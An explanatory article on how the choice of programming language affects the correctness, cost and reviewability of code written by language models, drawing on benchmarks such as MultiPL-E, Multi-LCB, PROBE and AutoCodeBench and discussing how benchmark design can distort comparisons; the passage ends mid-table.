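# Programming language choice, the reliability of code written by language models, and human review

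## How a programming language could affect code written by a model

A programming language is a formal notation for writing instructions for computers. Hundreds exist, and developers could write most everyday software in any of a dozen, including Python, JavaScript, Java and Rust. They have traditionally chosen a language based on how fast the finished program runs, what ready-made code is available and what their team already knows. Large language models, which power products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the same program in any of these languages. The *target language*, the one a person asks the model to use, may affect how often the program is correct, what it costs to get it right, and how well people can check it.

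Checking code has become a large part of the job. Anthropic, an AI company, filed its *Form S-1* (2026), a prospectus for selling shares to the public, with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports from the filing that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of typing it line by line. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes, but Claude's share has clearly grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, put Claude's share of the code entering the company's codebase at over 80% for May, up from a few percent before February 2025. It added that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code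 as fast as Claude writes it.

### From tokens to a working program

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After `price = prices.`, the token `get` will probably have a high probability and `banana` a very low one. The model learns these probabilities by training on a huge amount of existing text, including public code. Later stages of training often reward programs that pass tests, but this procedure doesn't run the program while the model is writing it, so the code can look right and still fail the first time it is run.

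Compilers, type checkers and tests can find such failures. A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can execute, and it rejects code that breaks the language's grammar, for instance by missing a bracket. A *type checker*, often part of the compiler, rejects code that uses a value of the wrong type. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list. Java and Rust have *static typing*, which means that these checks happen before the program runs. Python has *dynamic typing*, so a mismatch appears only when the program reaches the faulty line. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. The type checker covers every line, including lines that no test reaches, but it does not check whether the program's answers are right. Tests do, but only for the inputs somebody thought of.

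A *coding agent* is a model that edits files, runs tools such as compilers and tests, reads the output and tries again. InfoQ (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The model's output includes a request to run a tool, the surrounding program runs it, and the result is added to the prompt for the next round. An error message therefore becomes part of the text from which the model predicts what to write next. The wording of tool output can matter. For *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) built a test script for five models. The first version printed nothing on success, which gave two of the smaller models trouble, so the researchers changed it to print PASS and FAIL.

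### A missing price and a discount with the wrong sign

Suppose a shop keeps its prices, in cents, in a table, and a model has to write a function that looks up an item and subtracts a discount. In Python it might write this:

```python
def total(prices, item, discount):
    price = prices.get(item)
    return price - discount
```

For tea at 400 cents and a discount of 50, the function returns 350. If the table has no entry for cocoa, `get` returns `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. The program then stops with an error on the next line, because Python cannot subtract 50 from `None`. The error occurs only when somebody asks for cocoa, which may be months after the code went into use.

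A direct translation into Rust does not compile:

```rust
use std::collections::HashMap;

fn total(prices: &HashMap<String, i64>, item: &str, discount: i64) -> i64 {
    let price = prices.get(item);
    price - discount      // compile error
}
```

In Rust, `get` returns an `Option`, a type with two cases: `Some`, which holds a value, and `None`. Subtraction works on numbers and not on an `Option`, so the programmer has to say what happens in each case:

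```rust
fn total(prices: &HashMap<String, i64>, item: &str, discount: i64) -> Option<i64> {
    match prices.get(item) {
        Some(price) => Some(price - discount),
        None => None,
    }
}
```

Leaving out the `None` line causes a compile error. The return type has changed, so any code that calls `total` must also deal with a missing total.

If the function adds the discount instead of subtracting it, a 400-cent tea with a discount of 50 costs 450 cents. Python still runs the function and Rust still compiles it, since adding two whole numbers is legal in both languages. A test that expects 350 would catch the mistake, but a test with a discount of zero would not. Mark Seemann, a programmer who favours strict type systems, likewise says in the ploeh blog's *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* that types can eliminate whole categories of error, but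 never the bugs that come from misunderstanding what the customer wanted.

A reviewer of the Rust version doesn't need to trace whether an absent price can reach the subtraction or whether some caller passes the discount as text. The reviewer still has to check the sign, whether a discount of 10 means ten cents or ten percent, whether a discount may exceed the price, and whether returning nothing is the right response to an unknown item.

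Rust makes the programmer handle the missing case, but it does not ensure that they handle it well. The expression `prices.get(item).unwrap_or(&0)` compiles but treats every unknown item as free, so after the discount, an order for cocoa, which the shop does not sell, has a price of minus 50 cents. A plain `unwrap()` also compiles, and it crashes the program when the item is missing, much as in Python. A reviewer can at least search for the word `unwrap`, whereas the risky Python line looks like any other. If the programmer adds type annotations to the Python function, a separate type checker such as mypy will also report the fault before the program runs.

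To catch the wrong sign in every case, somebody has to write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. Here it might be that the total equals the price minus the discount for every item in the table. A *machine-checked proof* is a proof, verified by software, that the program meets its specification. With such a proof, the reviewer only has to check whether the specification is right.

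### Why one language might suit a model better than another

The most obvious way a programming language could affect a model's code is through the amount of training data available in that language. If models learn a language from examples, they should do worst in *low-resource languages*, those with little public code. Wu and colleagues cite The Stack v2, a public collection of source code for training models. After deduplication, it holds around 200 gigabytes each of Java and Python, but only 12 of Rust and even less of OCaml, a functional language with a small community. Makers of commercial models do not publish their training mix, so Wu and colleagues have to assume that its proportions are similar.

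The amount of training data in a language may also matter less than those figures suggest, because some of what a model learns from one language carries over to another. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained small models either on 64 billion tokens of one language, used twice, or on those tokens used once plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. For six of the seven languages tested, adding a second language improved the model's predictions of the first more than repetition did. For Python, adding a second language mostly made predictions slightly worse than repetition did.

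A second hypothesis is that strict language rules expose errors early, while the agent can still fix them. Seemann would design a language for models with as many built-in checks as possible, even ones that human programmers would find a nuisance. GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* presents static types as guardrails for AI. Neither source includes an experiment that tests the hypothesis.

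The same strictness also creates extra work. Rust's compiler enforces detailed rules about which part of a program may change a piece of memory and when, and a program with correct logic can still break them. Each rejection requires another round of reading and rewriting. Wu and colleagues saw agents repeatedly produce code that would not compile in less familiar languages. It is hard to tell from this alone whether strictness or unfamiliarity was the cause, because OCaml and Rust combine strict checking with scarce training data.

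Java helps to separate the effect of static typing from that of the amount of training data. It has about as much public code as Python but is statically typed, so a gap in the reliability of model-written code between these two languages is hard to attribute to the amount of data. Java and Rust are both statically typed, so the mere presence of static typing cannot explain a gap between them. The comparison is rough because these languages differ in many other ways.

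A language that allows shorter programs could also make a model's code more reliable, because a shorter program takes fewer tokens to write and has fewer places for mistakes. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a 300-token program would have no fatal mistakes with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, and a 600-token program with probability 55%. This calculation exaggerates the effect of length, because real mistakes are not independent and a model can write a long stretch of routine code with almost no risk. The bigger weakness of this hypothesis is that the finished program may be a small part of what an agent writes, since the agent also reasons, tests and revises. OCaml programs tend to be compact, yet every model that Wu and colleagues tried used significantly more tokens in OCaml than in Python on the same problems.

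The last hypothesis is about uniformity. Where a language has one customary way to do a thing, the next token should be easier to predict, and a human reader has fewer idioms to decode. Code in general benefits from this: another paper called *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), subtitled *A More Data-Hungry Regime*, found it easier for models to predict than ordinary prose, and put this down to strict syntax, standard templates and common idioms. Yang and colleagues looked for differences between programming languages. They trained 420 models, covering seven languages, ten model sizes and six amounts of data, and for each language fitted a curve of the form

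L(N, D) = (N₀/N)^a + (D₀/D)^b + L∞

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of training tokens. The other quantities are constants fitted for each language. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving L∞, the unpredictability that no amount of training removes. L∞ was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust at about the same level, then Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, and it was highest for Python. Yang and colleagues attribute the order to strict types and consistent conventions.

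This is suggestive, but it falls far short of showing that models write better C# than Python. Loss is averaged over tokens, so boilerplate lowers it without making the hard tokens any easier to predict. In a Java program, for example, the next few tokens after `public static void` are nearly certain. The order of the languages is also less certain than it looks, because in the paper's own experiment on mixing languages, models trained only on Java had a higher loss than models trained only on Python. And a model that predicts typical code very well can still make mistakes such as adding a discount instead of subtracting it.

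### What "better" means, and how to compare

A language can do well on one measure and badly on another, and popular claims often mix up the measures. The most common measure is correctness on the first attempt, or *pass@1*, which is the share of problems for which the model's first program passes every test. If 78 of 100 first programs pass, pass@1 is 78%. In the price function example, the faulty Rust version fails every test because it does not compile. The faulty Python version has the same oversight but passes as long as no test includes cocoa, so Python scores higher even though its program will crash later.

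When researchers measure correctness after repair, the agent can use the compile error to try again, so the early failure in Rust may only add a little time. For work on existing software, researchers usually report the *resolved rate*, the share of real repository issues (bug reports and requests in a project's shared code) that an agent fixes, judged by the repository's tests. Results also depend on which tests the agent can see. Wu and colleagues showed the agent their tests, reasoning that programmers also see tests in their daily work. Other experiments score with *holdout tests*, which the agent never sees, so it cannot simply fit its program to the known answers.

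A programming language can also affect cost, which is usually counted in tokens. With one exception, the accuracy of the models that Wu and colleagues tested varied little between languages, but the number of tokens varied substantially. They included failed attempts, which also cost money, but counted only the tokens that the models wrote. An agent also has to process its own history, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the prompt grows as the conversation does. If the prompt starts at 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000, three turns process 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 9,000 tokens of input. Six turns process 27,000, so doubling the number of turns triples the input. Providers often charge less for the repeated part, but a language that causes many failed compilations can still cost more than its output alone suggests.

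*Maintainability* is how easily another developer can understand, change and repair the code. The other measures don't capture it. Anthropic also treats it separately, defining good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build upon. It reported that Claude's code met the first requirement but was still catching up on the second. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly level with it by mid-2026.

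Whatever the measure, a comparison of languages also depends on the problems. A *same-task comparison* sets identical problems in every language. In a *different-task comparison* each language has its own problems, so that scores mix language with difficulty. Take an imaginary model that solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones in Python, and 95% and 40% in Rust. It is better at Rust on both. Its pass@1 on two sets of 100 problems would be:

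| Problem set | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Set A: 80 easy, 20 hard | 78% | 84% |
| Set B: 40 easy, 60 hard | 54% | 62% |

Rust has the higher score in both rows. But if a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) uses set A for Python and set B for Rust, its published scores will be 78% for Python and 62% for Rust, and a reader will conclude that the model is much worse at Rust.

Differences in difficulty can easily be that large. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the identity of the problem accounted for between 73% and 97% of the variation in token use, depending on the model, so their statistical analysis gave each problem its own baseline and compared languages only against that. *Multi-LCB* (2026) applies the same-task principle to a large collection of programming-contest problems. Many of the problems already required a program that reads text and prints text. *Multi-LCB*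 converted the tests for the rest, which came from LeetCode, to the same format so that a single testing system can score all the languages. This is possible because contest problems are written for entrants using many languages. A bug in a real Rust project has no Python equivalent, so comparisons based on real repositories are usually different-task comparisons.

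## The same contest problems in twelve languages

### Translating Python tests into other languages

Most early benchmarks for code-writing models covered only Python. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) extended two of them, HumanEval and MBPP, to 18 other languages so that the languages could be compared on the same tasks. HumanEval has 164 short problems, and MBPP is a larger set of beginners' exercises. For each problem, the model is given the first line of a function and a comment describing what the function should do. It writes the rest, and hidden tests check whether the function returns the right answers.

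Cassano and colleagues had to translate only the function's name and arguments, their types, the comment and the tests, because the model writes the body of the function itself. This avoided the hard task of translating whole programs from Python into languages such as Rust or Perl. The tests simply pass numbers, text or lists to the function and check the value it returns, so a translator of roughly 200 lines per language was enough. The translator also adapted the wording of the comments, so that a Python "dictionary" became a "hash" in Perl.

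OpenAI's Codex, the strongest of the three models tested, solved 45.9% of the HumanEval problems in Python at the first attempt. It scored 2.3 points higher in JavaScript, a difference small enough to be chance, and C++, Scala and TypeScript were also statistically level with Python. On MBPP, Codex scored highest in Python, at 60.3%, significantly ahead of every other language. Scores were generally higher in popular languages, with exceptions such as Lua, which accounted for only 0.2% of activity on GitHub but had Codex's ninth-best score on HumanEval.

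Static typing had no overall effect on Codex's scores in either benchmark. Cassano and colleagues also tested the effect of types within TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types added. When they replaced the types in each function's first line with `Any`, which accepts every value, the score fell by 2.5 points. Removing the optional types from the Python problems made no significant difference. They argue that types do not guide the model in general, and that the TypeScript score fell because code without proper types looks unlike the good TypeScript in the training data. They also ran Codex's TypeScript programs without checking the types first. The pass rate did not change significantly, which means that most of the programs the type checker had rejected were broken anyway.

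*MultiPL-E* also gives a reason for caution about the loss curves in Yang and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Code*, where Python was the least predictable language. Cassano and colleagues compared pass@1 with perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, across 11 languages and found no strong correlation. Perplexity was worst for JavaScript and TypeScript, two of Codex's best languages. The comparison is imperfect because the perplexity figures probably came from an older version of Codex.

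Small choices in the translation also changed the scores. Perl functions have no named arguments, so the translator added lines that named them. Without those lines, Codex's Perl score fell by 8 points. Switching from single-line to multi-line comments raised the score in Racket, a small functional language, by 1.9 points and lowered it in PHP by 3.1. A gap of two or three points between languages in such a test may therefore come from the prompt.

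### Recent problems with plain text as input

Another weakness of old benchmarks is that their problems and solutions end up in training data. LiveCodeBench continually collects new problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared, so researchers can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench covers only Python, but *Multi-LCB*, published in June 2026, extends it to C++, C#, Java, Rust, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript, Ruby, PHP, Kotlin and Scala.

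The *Multi-LCB* team converted LeetCode's tests, which normally call a function, to plain text. In one example, the function receives the list `[3, 2, 2]` and the number `2`, and should return `3`. After conversion, the program reads this text:

```
3 2 2
2
```

The prompts differ only in the name of the language. The team read about 500 of the problems and found none that depended on a peculiarity of Python. Each program has to print its answer. If the input is a table of numbers, the first line gives the number of rows. The prompt includes the sample inputs from the problem statement, but the scoring tests also use inputs that are not in the prompt. Each program gets six seconds and four gigabytes of memory per test.

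The team reports on 24 models, counting two of them twice because they ran at two levels of reasoning effort. All have open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and most date from 2025. The main results use problems from February to May 2025 and give pass@1 averaged over ten runs. These are some of the rows, in percent:

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | JavaScript | Go | Rust | Ruby | Scala |
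|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 49.4 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.3 | 39.7 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 25.8 | 20.5 | 39.5 | 27.0 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 22.1 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 21.8 |
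| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

How much harder Rust is than Python depends largely on the model. The gap is less than a point for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 26 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Qwen scores slightly higher in Python, so choosing between the two on Python scores would mean picking the worse one for Rust. Model size does not explain the pattern, since Seed-Coder-8B, one of the smallest models tested, scores about the same in every language.

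Small gaps in the table mean little. The published scores are consistent with a set of 131 problems, so one problem is worth about 0.8 points. Scores for the stronger models typically varied by two to four points between runs, not counting chance differences in which problems the contests set that spring.

### Static typing does not explain the gaps

The scores in *Multi-LCB* do not fit the first half of its conclusion that models have "weaker results in statically typed or less prevalent languages". C++ and Java are statically typed, and their average scores across all models are about 44%, close behind Python's 48%. Ruby, PHP and JavaScript are dynamically typed, yet their averages lie between 33% and 39%, in the same range as statically typed Go, Rust and Kotlin. The five highest-scoring entries all did slightly better in C++ than in Python. They did so by only one or two points, so it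 is safer to call the two languages level, but static typing clearly isn't lowering these models' scores.

Popularity fits the results somewhat better, because Scala is the least used language in the set and has the lowest average. But JavaScript fits poorly, because it landed in the same middle group as Kotlin even though 66% of developers used JavaScript and about 3% used Kotlin in the Stack Overflow survey that the team cites.

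Some of the gaps between languages probably have little to do with the models' ability to solve the problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript, although TypeScript is JavaScript with types added, and a model that can solve a problem in one can usually solve it in the other. The team ran the two languages on different systems, Deno and Node.js, and this model's JavaScript programs probably failed to read their input properly. The team warns that the strict input format may cause such failures.

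Old compilers may also have lowered the scores for Scala and C#, the only two languages in which GPT-OSS-120B scored below 66%. The main text of *Multi-LCB* lists Java 21 and .NET 8, Microsoft's current-generation system for C#, but an appendix lists Java 8, Mono (an older open-source system for C#) and Scala 2.11.8, which dates from 2016. If the appendix is right, a program could fail just because it used a feature added to the language in the past decade.

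The team checked its set-up against published Python scores for the same models and found an average difference of about three points, with a maximum of 8.6. This is reassuring about Python, but the check could not have revealed a problem with the Scala compiler.

The results for repeated attempts support the idea that many failures are incidental. Pass@10 is the share of problems for which at least one of ten programs passes every test:

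| Model and language | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Python | 71.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Scala | 54.1 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, Python | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, Rust | 47.7 | 82.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, Python | 64.4 | 84.0 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, Rust | 2.8 | 18.3 |

With ten attempts, GPT-OSS-120B's deficit in Scala shrinks from 17 points to three, and Qwen's deficit in Rust shrinks from 26 points to less than five. Both models can evidently write a correct program in the weaker language for nearly all the problems they can solve in Python, but less consistently. This matters for anyone who can test several candidates and keep the one that works. Nemotron's deficit in Rust, however, remains very large.

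### Python specialists and leaked problems

Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B is the clearest case of what *Multi-LCB* calls Python overfitting. In Python, it does about as well as GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, which scored 63.6%. In Rust, it scored 2.8%, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 61.9%. Another Nvidia model, OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B, fell from 56.0% in Python to 1.1% in Rust. *Multi-LCB* attributes this to the lack of explicit training in several languages.

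The evidence for specialisation is strong, since the problems are identical and the gaps are far too large to be chance. But "overfitting" is a slightly misleading word for it. Overfitting usually means that a model has adapted so closely to its training examples that it does badly on new ones, whereas Nemotron does well on new Python problems but can't carry that skill over to other languages. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model of the same size, scores 27.5% on Python, less than half of Nemotron's score, and 24.7% on Rust, almost nine times Nemotron's.

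The team also claims that contamination varies by language, meaning that problems or solutions leaked into the training data more in some languages than in others. Its evidence is a chart of monthly scores for the ten best models. Scores are higher on older problems and drop in steps around the dates when the models' training data ends, which suggests leakage. But the chart averages all 12 languages, so it cannot show a difference between them. An appendix has separate charts for each language, and there the team describes the decline as universal and suggests that newer problems may simply be harder.

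Comparing scores on all 1,055 problems with scores on the recent ones doesn't establish whether leakage differs by language. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores 11.6 points lower on the recent problems in Python, 10.8 lower in C++ and 11.1 lower in Rust, nearly the same drop in each. Qwen3-32B loses 19.9 points in Python and 11.3 in Rust, but it also started from a much higher score in Python.

For the GPT-OSS models, even the filter by date is uncertain. The team lists August 5, 2025 as the approximate end of the models' training data, which is after the last test problem appeared. But OpenAI released the models that day, so their training data probably ended earlier.

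*Multi-LCB* includes no proprietary models and none as strong as the leading systems of late 2026. GPT-OSS-120B scores nearly the same across languages, which suggests that differences between languages shrink in well-trained models, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking is about as strong overall and its scores vary more. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found wide variation between five languages, but each language had its own set of software projects, which may explain some of the variation.

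### Programs that do not compile, crash or give wrong answers

Pass@1 counts all failed programs the same. In an appendix, *Multi-LCB* breaks the failures down by cause and finds that wrong answers are the largest group for every model, in Python as well as in other languages. Compiled languages add further failures, such as missing imports and mismatched types. Crashes are more common in Java, C# and Go, where the program has to convert its input from text explicitly.

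In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) give figures for a breakdown of this kind. They gave six models 1,651 older contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, and collected five programs per problem and language. The models are from 2024 and 2025 and the problems have been public for years, so the study is more useful for comparing types of failure than for judging current ability.

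For each program, they recorded what happened on each test. A program that passes six tests out of ten, prints a wrong answer on three and crashes on one counts as 60% passed, 30% wrong and 10% crashed. A program that does not compile counts entirely as a compilation failure. The "passed" figures are therefore not the same as pass@1, which gives no credit for passing some of the tests. These are the averages for the strongest model and for the one with the most compilation failures, in percent:

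| Model and language | Passed | Wrong answer | Too slow | Crashed | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, Python | 70 | 23 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, C++ | 68 | 25 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Java | 69 | 24 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Rust | 67 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Python | 38 | 34 | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, C++ | 35 | 32 | 5 | 3 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Java | 35 | 33 | 5 | 9 | 18 |
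| Qwen2.5-14B, Rust | 24 | 17 | 4 | 13 | 42 |

Compilation failures account for all of Rust's deficit against Python. Without the programs that did not compile, Qwen2.5-14B passes 41% of tests in Rust (24 out of 58) and 38% in Python. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures are 71% and 70%. This calculation probably overstates Rust's pass rate a little, because the programs that compile are more likely to be solutions to easy problems. Difficulty matters far more than language here. GPT-4.1-mini's pass@1 across all languages falls from 77% on the easiest group of problems to 20% on the hardest.

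In a later study, *Unreliable in Practice?*, the same three researchers (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written for the *PROBE* problems in C++, Java, C or Rust. They added GPT-OSS-120B to the six earlier models and also tested a second prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors into types. On 600 examples the researchers had labelled by hand, it matched their labels in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of error.

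Rust produced 23,416 of the 52,669 compilation failures, more than three times as many as Java. With the ordinary prompt, 43% of Rust's compilation errors were plain type mismatches, the same proportion as in Java. Only 17% came from Rust's rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory, though people often blame those rules. In C++, more than half the errors were missing imports, where the program uses a standard tool without the line that loads it.

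Even the commercial models often omitted imports. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1-mini made 198 missing-import errors in C++, and Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash made 532, which was 93% of its compilation errors in that language. GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, with 102 compilation errors in C++ to Qwen2.5-14B's 2,486, and only one of the 102 was a missing import. This fits GPT-OSS-120B's nearly flat scores across languages in *Multi-LCB*.

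### The same mistake with three different outcomes

Among programs that compiled and then crashed, languages differed most clearly in numeric overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. Overflow accounted for 2,508 crashes in Rust (44% of Rust's total) and 62 in C++, but this does not mean that models are worse at arithmetic in Rust.

Suppose a program multiplies 50,000 by 50,000 and stores the result as a 32-bit whole number, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. In Java, the program continues with the wrong value, −1,794,967,296, and reports no error. In Rust's debug mode, which developers use for testing, the program stops and reports the overflow. Rust's optimised builds, which developers normally ship, skip this check unless somebody turns it on. In Python, whole numbers grow as needed, so the same calculation gives the correct answer, 2,500,000,000.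 Part of Python's lead on contest problems may come from avoiding errors like this one.

Reading input follows a similar pattern, causing 26% of the crashes in Java and 22% in Rust, but only 4% in C++ and 1% in C. The usual input functions in C and C++ skip over spaces and line breaks. This can make a carelessly written program work, but as Nogueira and colleagues point out, the program can also read the wrong values and produce a wrong answer without crashing. Their study counts only compilation failures and crashes, so it doesn't measure how often that happens.

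The three kinds of failure have very different consequences. A compilation failure takes time and tokens to fix, but the compiler usually identifies the faulty line, and the program cannot reach a user until somebody has fixed it. A crash is also easy to notice, but it happens only when an input triggers it, which may be after release. A silent wrong answer is used in the next step, such as an invoice or a medical dose, and somebody needs a test or an independent idea of the right answer to notice it. If two languages have the same pass@1, a reviewer is better off with the one in which more of the failures are compilation failures.

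In the *PROBE* experiment, models also repaired compilation failures more easily than wrong answers. Nogueira and colleagues gave each model up to two chances to revise a failed program. On average, the share of passed tests rose by five points and compilation failures fell by four, while wrong answers rose by one. But the model received the compiler's message after a compilation failure, whereas after a wrong answer it was told only that the program had failed the tests, without seeing the input or the expected result. With more informative feedback, models might have corrected more of the wrong answers.

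Removing a compilation error often uncovers another fault. When Nogueira and colleagues followed programs with a missing import through the revisions, 12% ended up passing every test, and 68% no longer had the original error but still failed. In Rust, feedback reduced compilation failures by eight percentage points and raised the share of passed tests by seven and the share of wrong answers by three. So some programs that had failed to compile now ran but gave the wrong answer.

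## Benchmarks that give each language different problems

### Elixir's first place in a Tencent benchmark

In August 2025, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent published a benchmark in which most language models scored higher in Elixir than in any of 19 other programming languages. Elixir is a functional language used mainly for web servers and messaging systems. It has little public code, so from the amount of training data one would expect it to rank near the bottom. The benchmark, *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested more than 30 models on 3,920 problems. Claude Opus 4, which had the highest average, solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems and 40.3% of the Python problems at the first attempt.

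Valim, who created Elixir, promoted the result in *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* (2026) and suggested reasons for it. Valim points out that an Elixir function cannot change its caller's data, that the examples in Elixir's documentation can run as tests, and that Elixir is still at version 1 after twelve years, so old code in the training data still works. Any of these could help a model. But the benchmark used different problems for each language, and Valim does not discuss how the team chose them.

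The team started with pieces of code from GitHub repositories. The model DeepSeek-V3 turned each piece into a complete solution and wrote test inputs for it. The team ran the solution on those inputs and recorded the outputs, so the expected answers came from running code rather than from a model's prediction. Finally, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problem statement from the solution and its tests.

The team did this for Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell. It didn't have enough varied material for the other 14 languages, so it translated leftover problems from those six. It translated Python problems into Elixir, Ruby, R, Julia, Swift and Racket, Java problems into C#, Kotlin, Scala and Dart, and C++ problems into Rust. The Elixir problems, for example, began as Python problems but are not in the benchmark's Python set. If the team had translated the same problems into every language, the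 benchmark would have compared the languages on the same tasks.

Each language ended up with between 184 and 200 problems. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| | Elixir | C# | Kotlin | Java | Python | Rust | Go | PHP | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one model | 97.5 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 78.7 | 63.3 | 61.3 | 69.1 | 52.8 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.3 | 74.9 | 72.5 | 55.9 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 37.2 | 28.1 | 52.4 |
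| o4-mini | 82.3 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 51.6 | 42.3 | 40.2 | 31.4 | 30.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.4 | 17.6 | 16.5 | 4.8 | 12.2 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |

The last row shows that Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a tiny model that can hardly write working Rust, solved more than a third of the Elixir problems, almost three times its share in Python. Many of the Elixir problems are probably easy, since such a small model is unlikely to have mastered the language.

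### A filter that works better in some languages than in others

Chou and colleagues wanted hard problems, so they let a fairly weak model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, try each problem ten times. They discarded a problem only if all ten programs passed. In Python, this removed 25.1% of the problems.

Requiring ten successes makes the filter very sensitive to occasional slips. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it solves the problem ten times out of ten with probability p¹⁰:

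| Chance per attempt | Chance of ten successes |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Easy Elixir problems can survive if the filter model gets a bit of syntax or the name of a library function wrong in just three programs out of ten, which can happen even if the model isn't hopeless at Elixir. The results for repeated attempts in *Multi-LCB* showed that even much stronger models are less consistent in their weaker languages.

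To illustrate the effect on scores, suppose there are 1,000 problems in Python and 1,000 equally difficult ones in Elixir, and 280 in each set are easy. A strong model solves all the easy problems and 30% of the other 720, so it scores 49.6% in both languages. On each attempt at an easy problem, the filter model has a 99% chance of solving it in Python and a 70% chance in Elixir. It never solves a harder problem ten times in a row.

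| | Python | Elixir |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems that the filter removes | 253 | 8 |
| Problems left | 747 | 992 |
| Problems left that the strong model solves | 243 | 488 |
| Strong model's score | 32.5% | 49.2% |

The strong model now appears to be almost 17 points better at Elixir, although it is equally good at both languages.

Chou and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2025, calling it a likely explanation for high scores in low-resource languages. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they state as fact that because the filter model is weak in these languages, "many problems that appear trivial to top models are not filtered out" (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A user called artem had pointed other members of the Elixir language's forum to the earlier passage.

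The team's data give a rough idea of how much the filter matters. To check for bias towards DeepSeek's models, the team tracked five models' scores through each stage of the process, using 3,600 problems in the six original languages. The difficulty filter lowered the scores by 18 to 23 points. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 47.1% to 25.7%. A later stage, in which another model removed problems whose tests did not match their descriptions, raised the scores by five to eight points. So if the difficulty filter removed almost nothing in Elixir, it gave Elixir an advantage of about 20 points, or half of Claude Opus 4's 40-point gap between Elixir and Python.

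The source of the other half is less clear. The filter also does not obviously explain the high scores in C#, which Chou and colleagues count as a popular language and which a coding model should write fairly well. Translation may have played a part. If the team kept only translations that ran correctly, as it did with the original solutions, problems that are awkward to express in Elixir would have been dropped before any model was tested. But translation from Python does not guarantee a high score, since Claude Opus 4 scored only 50.0% in Swift and 52.5% in R, whose problems were also translated from Python. A real advantage for Elixir could also account for some of the gap, and this benchmark cannot rule that out.

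### Elixir's lead shrinks in the smaller version

The team also made AutoCodeBench-Lite, a set of 1,586 problems for quicker tests. They counted how many models had solved each problem, dropped those with fewer than two successes, and then took problems in order from the fewest successes upwards until they had about 1,500. This removes both the problems that almost no model could solve and those that nearly every model could. Elixir's lead becomes much smaller:

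| Model | Elixir, full set | Python, full set | Elixir, Lite | Python, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
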